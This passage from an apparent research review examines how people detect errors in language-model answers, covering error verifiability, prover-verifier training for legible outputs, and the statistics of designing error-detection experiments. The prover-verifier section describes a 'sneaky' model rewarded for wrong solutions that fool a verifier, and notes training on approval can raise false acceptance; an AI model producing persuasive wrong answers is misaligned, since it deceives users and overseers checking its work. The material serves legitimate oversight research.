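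On MMLU exam questions, the raters again rejected a much smaller share of DeepSeek-V3's errors (16%) than of the small models' (49% to 66%). But they also accepted more of its correct answers (96%, compared with 65% to 77%), so much of the difference arose because the raters were more willing to accept whatever DeepSeek-V3 wrote. Its error verifiability was still lower, at 0.56, compared with 0.63 to 0.65 for the small models.

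### More convincing errors or harder questions?

The strongest models left few errors to study. Zhu and colleagues drew 200 questions from each set, so an accuracy of 98.5% leaves the equivalent of three wrong answers. Some of those may not have been real errors. Vendrow and colleagues reviewed 300 of the grade-school problems and found that faulty questions or answer keys had caused 48% of the mistakes attributed to models. If the answer key is wrong, a rater who accepts a correct answer appears to have missed an error. If half of a model's supposed errors were correct answers and raters accepted them all, raters who caught half of the real errors would seem to catch only a quarter.

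On the exam questions, the grading software counted any response as wrong if it couldn't find a letter for the chosen option. Grok-4 scored only 71.6% on MMLU, which is surprisingly low for such a strong model, so some of its responses marked wrong may have been correct.

Even genuine errors are hard to compare between models, because the questions a stronger model still gets wrong are mostly hard ones. In an invented example, raters catch 80% of errors on easy questions and 20% on hard ones, whichever model made them. A weak model makes 100 errors, 70 on easy questions, and the raters catch 62%. A strong model makes ten errors, one on an easy question, and the raters catch 26%. The rate drops only because a larger share of the strong model's errors are on hard questions, even though its explanations are no more convincing.

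Grouping answers by the rater's first judgment removes some of this difference, but questions within each group can still vary in difficulty. A better comparison would use only questions that both models get wrong, as Wen and colleagues did. They found a large increase in false acceptance, but it came from training on approval in unusual conditions, which hardly improved accuracy.

The scores may also have been lower because the raters had to give a verdict immediately after reading an explanation, though they could reason first when they saw only the answer. On the 40 answers from the human study, letting them reason about the explanation raised their accuracy from 84.8% to 90.8%. A careful reader might therefore catch more of the stronger models' errors than these results suggest.

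A user can miss an error because the question was hard or because the explanation was persuasive. The cause hardly matters to the user, but a developer needs to know it, because better explanations can fix only the second problem.

Signs of error unrelated to explanations can also disappear. The later models that Zhou and colleagues tested gave fewer obvious non-answers and were less affected by how people phrased a question. If their wrong answers are also less affected by phrasing, asking again in different words will expose fewer mistakes.

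### Training models to be checkable

Developers can reward explanations for being easy to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) tried this at OpenAI with grade-school maths problems. They first trained a model only to get the right answer. As it became more accurate, it began to solve each problem in several ways, and its solutions eventually became largely unintelligible. People given 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate, especially on problems the model could not reliably solve.

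The researchers then used two models, a large "prover" that wrote solutions and a much smaller "verifier" that estimated whether they were correct. Training alternated between them:

1. The verifier learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, using problems with known answers.
2. The prover learned to play two roles. In its "helpful" role it earned rewards for correct solutions that the verifier found convincing, and in its "sneaky" role for incorrect solutions that did so.
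3. The new solutions, including the sneaky ones, went into the verifier's next round of training.

An ideal verifier would accept every correct solution from the helpful prover (completeness) and reject every incorrect one, however cleverly written (soundness). In practice, the researchers looked for improvement on both. Over successive rounds, the verifier became harder to fool and the helpful prover became more accurate.

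People also judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately as training went on, under the same 45-second limit. By the end, they did about as well as they had with the model's solutions before any of this training, while the model had become much more accurate. The sneaky solutions became harder for people to judge, although Kirchner and colleagues warn that this part of the study had design flaws.

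Whether the method worked depended on the relative size of the two models. A verifier with a thousandth of the prover's computing power worked, but one with a ten-thousandth made training unstable. A verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust, and the resulting solutions were hard to read.

Training a model to write checkable answers also reduced its accuracy. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports that Kirchner and colleagues' model reached 60% accuracy on grade-school maths, compared with 80% when they trained only for correctness. Researchers call this loss the legibility tax.

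Kim and Lee avoided it by using two models. The first learns only to solve problems. The second, the "translator", rewrites the first model's solution in a form the verifier can check, without changing the final answer. In a test with small models, the solver was right on 57.0% of problems and the translated solutions on 56.9%. A single model trained in a way similar to the older method was right on 22.3%, though Kim and Lee note that it might have done better if it could reason before writing its solution.

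They did not test the translated solutions on people, and their reward may not make the solver's errors easier to spot. When the solver is wrong, the translator loses less than two points for an especially convincing solution, but a fixed two points for any solution the verifier finds less convincing than average. The translator therefore still has some incentive to make wrong answers look convincing, and the method relies on the verifier learning to reject them.

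Both experiments used maths problems with known answers, where a weak verifier can follow the steps of a solution even if it could not have found them. An explanation of a factual answer may contain no steps to follow, only claims that the verifier has to look up or already know.

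## How should an experiment on error detection be designed?

People's AUCs in the experiments described so far range from about 0.45 to 0.84. Some of this variation reflects real differences between groups of people, but the researchers' choices of errors, questions and instructions also affect the AUC.

### Errors and questions

A researcher can show people mistakes that a model made, or plant mistakes in its answers. Real mistakes are the ones users meet, but they fall mostly on hard questions, so people who rate the wrong answers lower may only have noticed that the questions were hard. Planting avoids this, because half of the participants can see the right answer to a question and the other half a wrong one. But a planted mistake may be too easy to catch, as when the researcher changes only the conclusion, which then contradicts the rest of the answer. It may also be too convincing,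 if a model was told to argue for the wrong answer.

Planting errors can also make stronger models look worse than they are. Recchia and colleagues describe consultancy experiments, in which a model argues for an assigned answer that is right half the time. They cite work by Khan and colleagues in which judges agreed more often with stronger models and so judged less accurately. In ordinary use, a stronger model would also make fewer errors, but fixing the share of errors at one half removes that benefit.

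*The Decision to Verify* combined the two approaches. The researchers sampled GPT-4.1 until they had a correct and an incorrect answer to each question, then trimmed a few words or links so that the two had a similar structure. This method leaves out questions on which the model makes the same mistake every time.

The same researchers had planned to use questions that two models had both answered badly on a public comparison site. Newer models got most of them right, so the researchers wrote five of their six questions themselves.

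A random sample of users' questions shows how well people judge answers in daily life, but it contains few errors. Spreading the questions evenly across levels of model confidence, as Steyvers and colleagues did, supplies more errors but overrepresents low-confidence answers. Researchers can correct for this by weighting the answers. If 60% of ordinary answers have a model confidence above 0.75, but only 25% of the answers in the experiment do, each of those answers should count 0.60 ÷ 0.25 = 2.4 times as much. Weighting makes the result less precise, because a few confident errors can then dominate it.

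### The share of wrong answers

For a fixed number of ratings, the AUC is most precise when about half of the answers are wrong. Medical researchers often build their test sets this way. In *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists*, 17 radiologists read 500 mammograms. Half of the mammograms showed cancer, a far higher share than in a screening clinic.

The formula for the AUC doesn't depend on the share of errors, but people's behaviour might. Someone who keeps finding mistakes may read more suspiciously than an ordinary user. Giving one group 50% wrong answers and another group 10% would measure this effect, though the second group would need more people to reach the same precision.

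Researchers must also decide what to tell participants about how often the model is wrong. If they say nothing, participants' calibration error partly reflects bad guesses about the error rate. If they say that exactly 20 of the 40 answers are wrong, participants can count their rejections and adjust their last few judgments to reach 20. Saying that each answer has a 50% chance of being wrong avoids both problems.

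### What participants believe and know

To find out whether people judge a model's answer by its agreement with their own, researchers have to record each person's answer before showing the model's. But this may change the judgment, because someone who has committed to an answer may defend it, or may read the model's answer more critically than a user who never tried the question.

Fogliato and colleagues tested whether predicting rearrest before seeing an AI's recommendation affects people's final predictions. One group made a prediction first and could revise it after seeing the recommendation, while another saw the case and the recommendation together. They found no clear difference in accuracy or AUC between the groups. But Guo and colleagues reanalysed the experiment and found that the best score a perfect decision-maker could have reached differed between the groups, so similar results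 may not mean similar judgment. It is safer to ask a random half of the participants for a prior answer and check whether their ratings differ from the rest.

An experiment should measure participants' knowledge with a short test on the same subject, which would probably be more informative than their self-descriptions. Recchia and colleagues asked their freelancers about medical, legal and language experience, and none of it detectably predicted how much probability they gave to the right answers. The test should use different questions from the experiment, because a test on the same questions would measure participants' prior answers instead.

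### Looking things up, payment and feedback

If participants can't look things up, the experiment measures only how well they judge the text itself. Letting them search is closer to ordinary use, but the result then also depends on how often they check and what they find. Either rule is hard to enforce online. In *The Decision to Verify*, the search button first led to a version of DuckDuckGo without AI summaries, but people in a pilot abandoned it for Google, so the researchers switched to Google too. Recchia and colleagues had their freelancers record their screens while searching. They also let freelancers pass the work to someone else, and at least one did, which would make any measure of that freelancer's knowledge less accurate.

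Payment can reward the wrong behaviour. If the model is right 90% of the time and participants earn money for each correct verdict, most will earn more by accepting everything. Participants who state probabilities can instead lose money in proportion to

penalty = (stated probability − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. Suppose someone believes an answer is 70% likely to be correct. Stating 70% gives an expected penalty of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21, and stating 100% gives 0.30, so honesty pays. With a penalty equal to the plain distance, stating 70% would cost 0.42 and stating 100% only 0.30, so people would do better to exaggerate.

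The size of the payment matters too. *The Decision to Verify* paid £12.50 an hour and offered another £0.10 for each correct answer, about half a minute's pay. Recchia and colleagues offered a £6 bonus, but to earn it a participant had to question GPT-3.5 so well that it became at least ten percentage points more accurate by imitating them. Nobody achieved this, although one person's dialogues raised the model's accuracy from 75% to 84.9%. The bonus offer made no difference, but this is weak evidence about the effect of paying people for their own correct judgments.

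Feedback after each answer lets people learn how good the model is, as Pescetelli and Yeung's participants did, so an experiment on how people judge an unfamiliar chatbot should withhold feedback until the end. An experiment on regular users could give feedback after each answer and compare early ratings with late ones.

### Checking the answer key

Mistakes in the answer key pull the AUC towards 0.5. If the mislabelled answers are otherwise typical,

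measured AUC = 0.5 + (true AUC − 0.5) × (1 − a − b)

where a is the share of answers marked wrong that are really right, and b is the share marked right that are really wrong. For strong models, a can be large. Faulty questions caused 48% of the apparent mistakes that Vendrow and colleagues reviewed in one set of maths problems. At that rate, a true AUC of 0.70 would come out as 0.60 even if every answer marked right really was right.

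Steyvers and colleagues had people score all 336 trivia answers, and the human scores matched an automatic scorer's for 97% of them. Answer keys can also go out of date. One question in *The Decision to Verify* asked which country has the most forest per person. The answer was Suriname during the experiment, but the sources changed soon afterwards and now list Guyana first.

### Percent correct, AUC and signal detection

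Signal detection theory measures discrimination and response bias separately. It assumes that each answer gives the reader some impression of plausibility, and that the reader accepts every answer above a cut-off. If H is the share of correct answers accepted and F the share of wrong answers accepted, then

sensitivity d′ = z(H) − z(F)

criterion c = −[z(H) + z(F)] ÷ 2

z turns a share into a position on a standard bell curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. A d′ of 0 means the reader can't tell correct answers from incorrect ones, and a negative c means they lean towards accepting answers.

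Suppose a reader accepts 80% of correct answers and 70% of wrong ones. The z-scores of these rates are 0.84 and 0.52. The reader's ability to tell correct answers from wrong ones is d′ = 0.84 − 0.52 = 0.32, and their bias is c = −(0.84 + 0.52) ÷ 2 = −0.68, where a negative value means they lean toward accepting answers. If a general warning then makes the reader stricter but no better at telling the answers apart, c rises and d′ stays the same.

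| | Before the warning | After the warning |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct answers accepted** | 80% | 60% |
| **Wrong answers accepted** | 70% | 47.5% |
| **Sensitivity d′** | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| **Criterion c** | −0.68 | −0.10 |
| **Judged correctly if half are wrong** | 55% | 56% |
| **Judged correctly if 10% are wrong** | 75% | 59% |

The warning slightly raised the percentage of answers the reader judged correctly in one set and greatly lowered it in the other. The reader's sensitivity stayed the same, so their ability to tell correct from incorrect answers didn't change.

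If the two bell curves have equal width, the AUC is the share of a standard bell curve below d′ ÷ √2, which is 0.59 for this reader. An AUC computed from the yes-or-no verdicts would be only 0.55, because a verdict doesn't record whether an answer seemed barely plausible or obviously correct. AUCs from verdicts and from ratings are therefore not directly comparable. In Zhu and colleagues' study, the undergraduates' verdicts implied an AUC of 0.84. With ratings, they might have reached about 0.92, if they were equally good at accepting correct answers and rejecting wrong ones.

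Sensitivity (d′) relies on the curves having equal width, which they may not, but researchers can check this with ratings. It is also infinite for someone who accepts every correct answer and rejects at least one wrong one, so researchers usually add half an answer to each count. It is best to collect both ratings and verdicts, as the radiologists' study *Artificial intelligence–assisted breast ultrasound* did by recording a score and a recall decision for every case.

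### How precise is one person's AUC?

Medical researchers often plan the size of a study with a formula by Hanley and McNeil, as in *The utility of angiopoietin-2 and blood cell-derived biomarker indices*. For an AUC of A, based on n₁ correct and n₀ wrong answers, the standard error is the square root of

[A(1 − A) + (n₁ − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n₀ − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] ÷ (n₁ × n₀)

with Q₁ = A ÷ (2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A² ÷ (1 + A). Q₁ is the chance that two random correct answers both get a higher rating than one random wrong answer. Q₂ is the chance that one correct answer gets a higher rating than two wrong ones.

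For a participant with an AUC of 0.6 who rates 20 correct and 20 wrong answers, Q₁ is 0.429 and Q₂ is 0.45. The formula gives

(0.24 + 19 × 0.069 + 19 × 0.09) ÷ 400 = 0.0081

and a standard error of 0.09. The 95% interval runs from about 0.42 to 0.78, so 40 answers can't show whether this person does better than chance. If only four of the 40 answers were wrong, the standard error would be 0.14.

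Averaging over many people removes most of this noise, but correlations between people's AUCs and their other traits remain unreliable. If true AUCs varied between people with a standard deviation of 0.05, only about a quarter of the variance in measured AUCs would come from real differences between people. The measured correlation between AUC and knowledge would then be half the true correlation.

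In *Sample size and power analysis for ROC AUC differences in diagnostic tests*, Emir, Can and colleagues (2026) calculated how many cases are needed to compare two AUCs, starting from an AUC of 0.80. Detecting a difference of 0.10 required 36 to 142 cases in each group (with and without the disease), and detecting a difference of 0.02 required 909 to 3,709. In an experiment on error detection, the cases would be the answers, not the people who rate them. Fine-grained scores required 24–53% fewer cases than coarse ones, which favours asking raters for a percentage rather than a rating on a five-point scale.

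### Questions are a sample too

Researchers want to draw conclusions about questions in general, not only the ones they used. However, the usual analysis treats participants, but not questions, as a sample from a larger population. Running separate analyses by participant and by question still produces too many false positives, as *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI* explains. A mixed-effects model is better because it estimates variation across participants and across questions at the same time.

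The choice of questions can affect an experiment's results more than the choice of people. In Recchia and colleagues' second study, the log-odds that participants gave to the right answer had a standard deviation of 0.85 between questions and 0.29 between people. With 48 questions and 106 people, the choice of questions added about 19 times as much variance to the overall average as the choice of people did. Most of this variance cancels out when comparing two groups that see the same questions. It remains when comparing correct and wrong answers if each question has only one answer, because the two sets of answers then come from different questions.

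The model's AUC also depends on which questions are chosen. For GPT-3.5's AUC of 0.751 on Steyvers and colleagues' 350 questions, the Hanley–McNeil formula gives a standard error of about 0.026. The limited number of ratings per person adds less uncertainty, roughly 0.014, to the average for 41 participants. The study's error bars for people reflect only variation between participants. Still, the gap of 0.162 between the model's AUC and people's is far too large for this uncertainty to explain.

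*Power Analysis and Effect Size in Mixed Effects Models* describes an online calculator by Westfall and colleagues that estimates how many people and questions an experiment needs. It requires estimates of how much variance comes from each, which a pilot can supply. For AUCs, *Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies* presents similar software, made for studies of radiologists reading scans. Large statistical models can also be too complicated for the data. Several of the models Recchia and colleagues used failed to produce a stable estimate, so the researchers also reported simpler ones.

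### Two traps in comparing people with models

Pooling ratings from different people can lower the AUC because they use the scale differently, a problem that doesn't arise when one model rates every answer. Suppose one reader rates a correct answer at 90 and a wrong one at 80, and another rates a correct answer at 60 and a wrong one at 50. Each reader has an AUC of 1, but the pooled AUC is 0.75 because the second reader's correct answer has a lower rating than the first reader's wrong one. Steyvers and colleagues avoided this by computing each participant's AUC and averaging the results.

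Averaging the ratings of each answer across readers raises the AUC because individual mistakes cancel. If five readers each had an AUC of 0.59 and made independent errors, their average rating would have an AUC of about 0.69. The higher figure would overstate how well one person using a chatbot alone can tell correct answers from incorrect ones.

Ties can also distort the AUC. Steyvers and colleagues' printed formula gives them no credit, which *The Area Under the ROC Curve as a Measure of Clustering Quality* (2020) calls "pessimistic". This lowers the AUC by half the share of tied pairs, compared with giving ties half credit.

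People produce many ties because they like round numbers, while a model's probabilities are rarely equal. A participant who used the eleven multiples of ten from 0 to 100 equally often would lose about 0.045. One who used only 50, 75 and 100 equally often would lose 0.17, about as much as the discrimination gap for GPT-3.5.

The published AUCs may not be too low despite the printed formula, because statistical software normally gives ties half credit and the researchers may have used it. They have released their data and code, which can be checked before anyone corrects the AUCs. Bare answers gave people little reason to vary their ratings, so they should have produced many ties. Yet the AUC was no lower for bare answers than for long explanations, which suggests that ties did get credit.

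### Bad sorting or the wrong amount of trust?

The AUC measures how people rate answers, but a user also has to decide whose answer to use. Guo and colleagues measure the cost of siding with the AI on the wrong occasions, and of doing so too often or too rarely, by comparing four scores:

- R₀, the better of always following the AI and always keeping one's own answer
- R, the score of an ideal decision-maker who uses all the available information
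- Rₘ, the score of an ideal decision-maker who must side with the AI in as many disagreements as the person did
- B, the person's actual score

reliance loss = (R − Rₘ) ÷ (R − R₀)

discrimination loss = (Rₘ − B) ÷ (R − R₀)

In the earlier example, a person is right on 70 of 100 yes-or-no questions and a model is right on 80, with independent errors. They disagree on 38 questions, of which the model gets 24 right and the person 14. Someone who always knew whom to believe would get 94 right, and someone who always followed the model would get 80. Suppose the person follows the model in 30 disagreements and is right on 20 of them, then keeps their own answer in the other eight and is right on four. With the 56 questions that both got right, the person's final score is also 80. An ideal decision-maker who also had to follow the model in 30 disagreements would get 88. The reliance loss is therefore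 (94 − 88) ÷ (94 − 80) = 0.43, and the discrimination loss is (88 − 80) ÷ (94 − 80) = 0.57. The person loses more by misjudging when to follow the model than by following it too often.

Guo and colleagues applied this to an experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which people answered questions from a law school admission test with an AI's help. Bansal and colleagues had suspected that explanations failed to help because they made people rely on the AI too much. Guo and colleagues found that people did rely on it too much, but that this hurt their performance very little. Nearly all of the loss came from misjudging which of the AI's answers to accept.

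In another experiment, on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than people that even an ideal decision-maker gained little by also considering the people's answers. Researchers can estimate this possible gain, R − R₀, in a pilot, and choose other questions if the gain is close to zero.

The ideal score is hard to estimate when every question has its own text. Calculating it from the experiment's own results assumes that an ideal reader could tell whether every answer is correct, so some of the measured discrimination loss may be unavoidable. Guo and colleagues treat the score calculated this way as an upper bound and get a lower bound by grouping similar cases.

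### A worked design

The following experiment would test three possible ways people judge a model's answers. They may check whether the answer matches their own, use their knowledge to check the model's explanation, or respond to features of the text such as length and tone.

The experiment should use a 2026 model with public weights, so that researchers can compute its confidence. The main set has 240 questions, half on medicine and half on law. The model sometimes answers each question correctly and sometimes gives a particular wrong answer, and both answers are listed as options. Two specialists independently check the answer key.

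The participants are 180 people with medical training and 180 with legal training. Each rates 48 answers, 24 in each subject, so everyone is a specialist for half of the questions and a layperson for the rest. Three things vary:

- Chance decides whether a participant sees the right or the wrong answer to each question.
- A third of the answers appear alone, a third with the model's own explanation, and a third with the same explanation rewritten to a fixed length and a neutral tone, without changing its claims.
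- Half of the participants choose their own answer and state their confidence in it before seeing the model's.

Each question gets 72 ratings, three for each combination of correctness, text, training and prior-answer condition. Participants know that each answer has a 50% chance of being wrong. They can't look anything up, get no feedback, and lose money according to the squared penalty. They also take a test of 20 other questions in each subject.

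The answer each participant sees is chosen at random, so whether the model agrees with them is random too. Researchers can therefore measure the effect of agreement itself, rather than just compare people who happened to agree with the model and people who didn't. If participants judged answers by agreement alone, their AUC would equal the share of questions they got right on their own, perhaps 0.55 outside their field and 0.70 within it.

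| | Agreement | Checking with knowledge | Textual cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Answer alone** | AUC equals the share people get right on their own | Same as for agreement | AUC about 0.5 |
| **Adding the model's explanation** | No change | AUC rises, mostly in people's own field | AUC rises equally in both fields if the cues are informative; otherwise only confidence changes |
| **Rewriting the explanation** | No change | The gain remains | The gain shrinks or disappears |
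| **People whose own answer was wrong** | They rate the wrong answer above the right one | With an explanation, specialists rate the right one higher | They rate answers like everyone else |

People probably do all three to some extent, so a mixed-effects model should estimate each effect while controlling for the others. It should also include people's confidence in their own answers. Otherwise, people who judged an answer only by whether it matched their own, but gave the match more weight when they felt sure, could seem to be checking the explanation.

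If the effect of an explanation on d′ varies between questions with a standard deviation of 0.5, this experiment would have about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.04 in AUC between two kinds of text. With 24 questions instead of 240, the difference would have to be at least about 0.08 to have the same chance of being detected, no matter how many participants there were.

The main set can't show how people compare with the model in ordinary use, because it contains only questions the model answers inconsistently. Each participant therefore also rates 12 answers from a second set of 120, which are the model's first attempts at questions from real users. The researchers pick 60 right and 60 wrong answers and weight them to match ordinary use. Before weighting, a model AUC of 0.75 on this set would have a standard error of about 0.045, small enough to detect a gap as large as the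 one for GPT-3.5. Steyvers and colleagues' payments imply a pace of about a minute per question, so each participant's 60 ratings across both sets would take about an hour. The second set also includes mistakes the model makes every time, so the researchers can test whether people catch these more or less often than mistakes it makes only sometimes.
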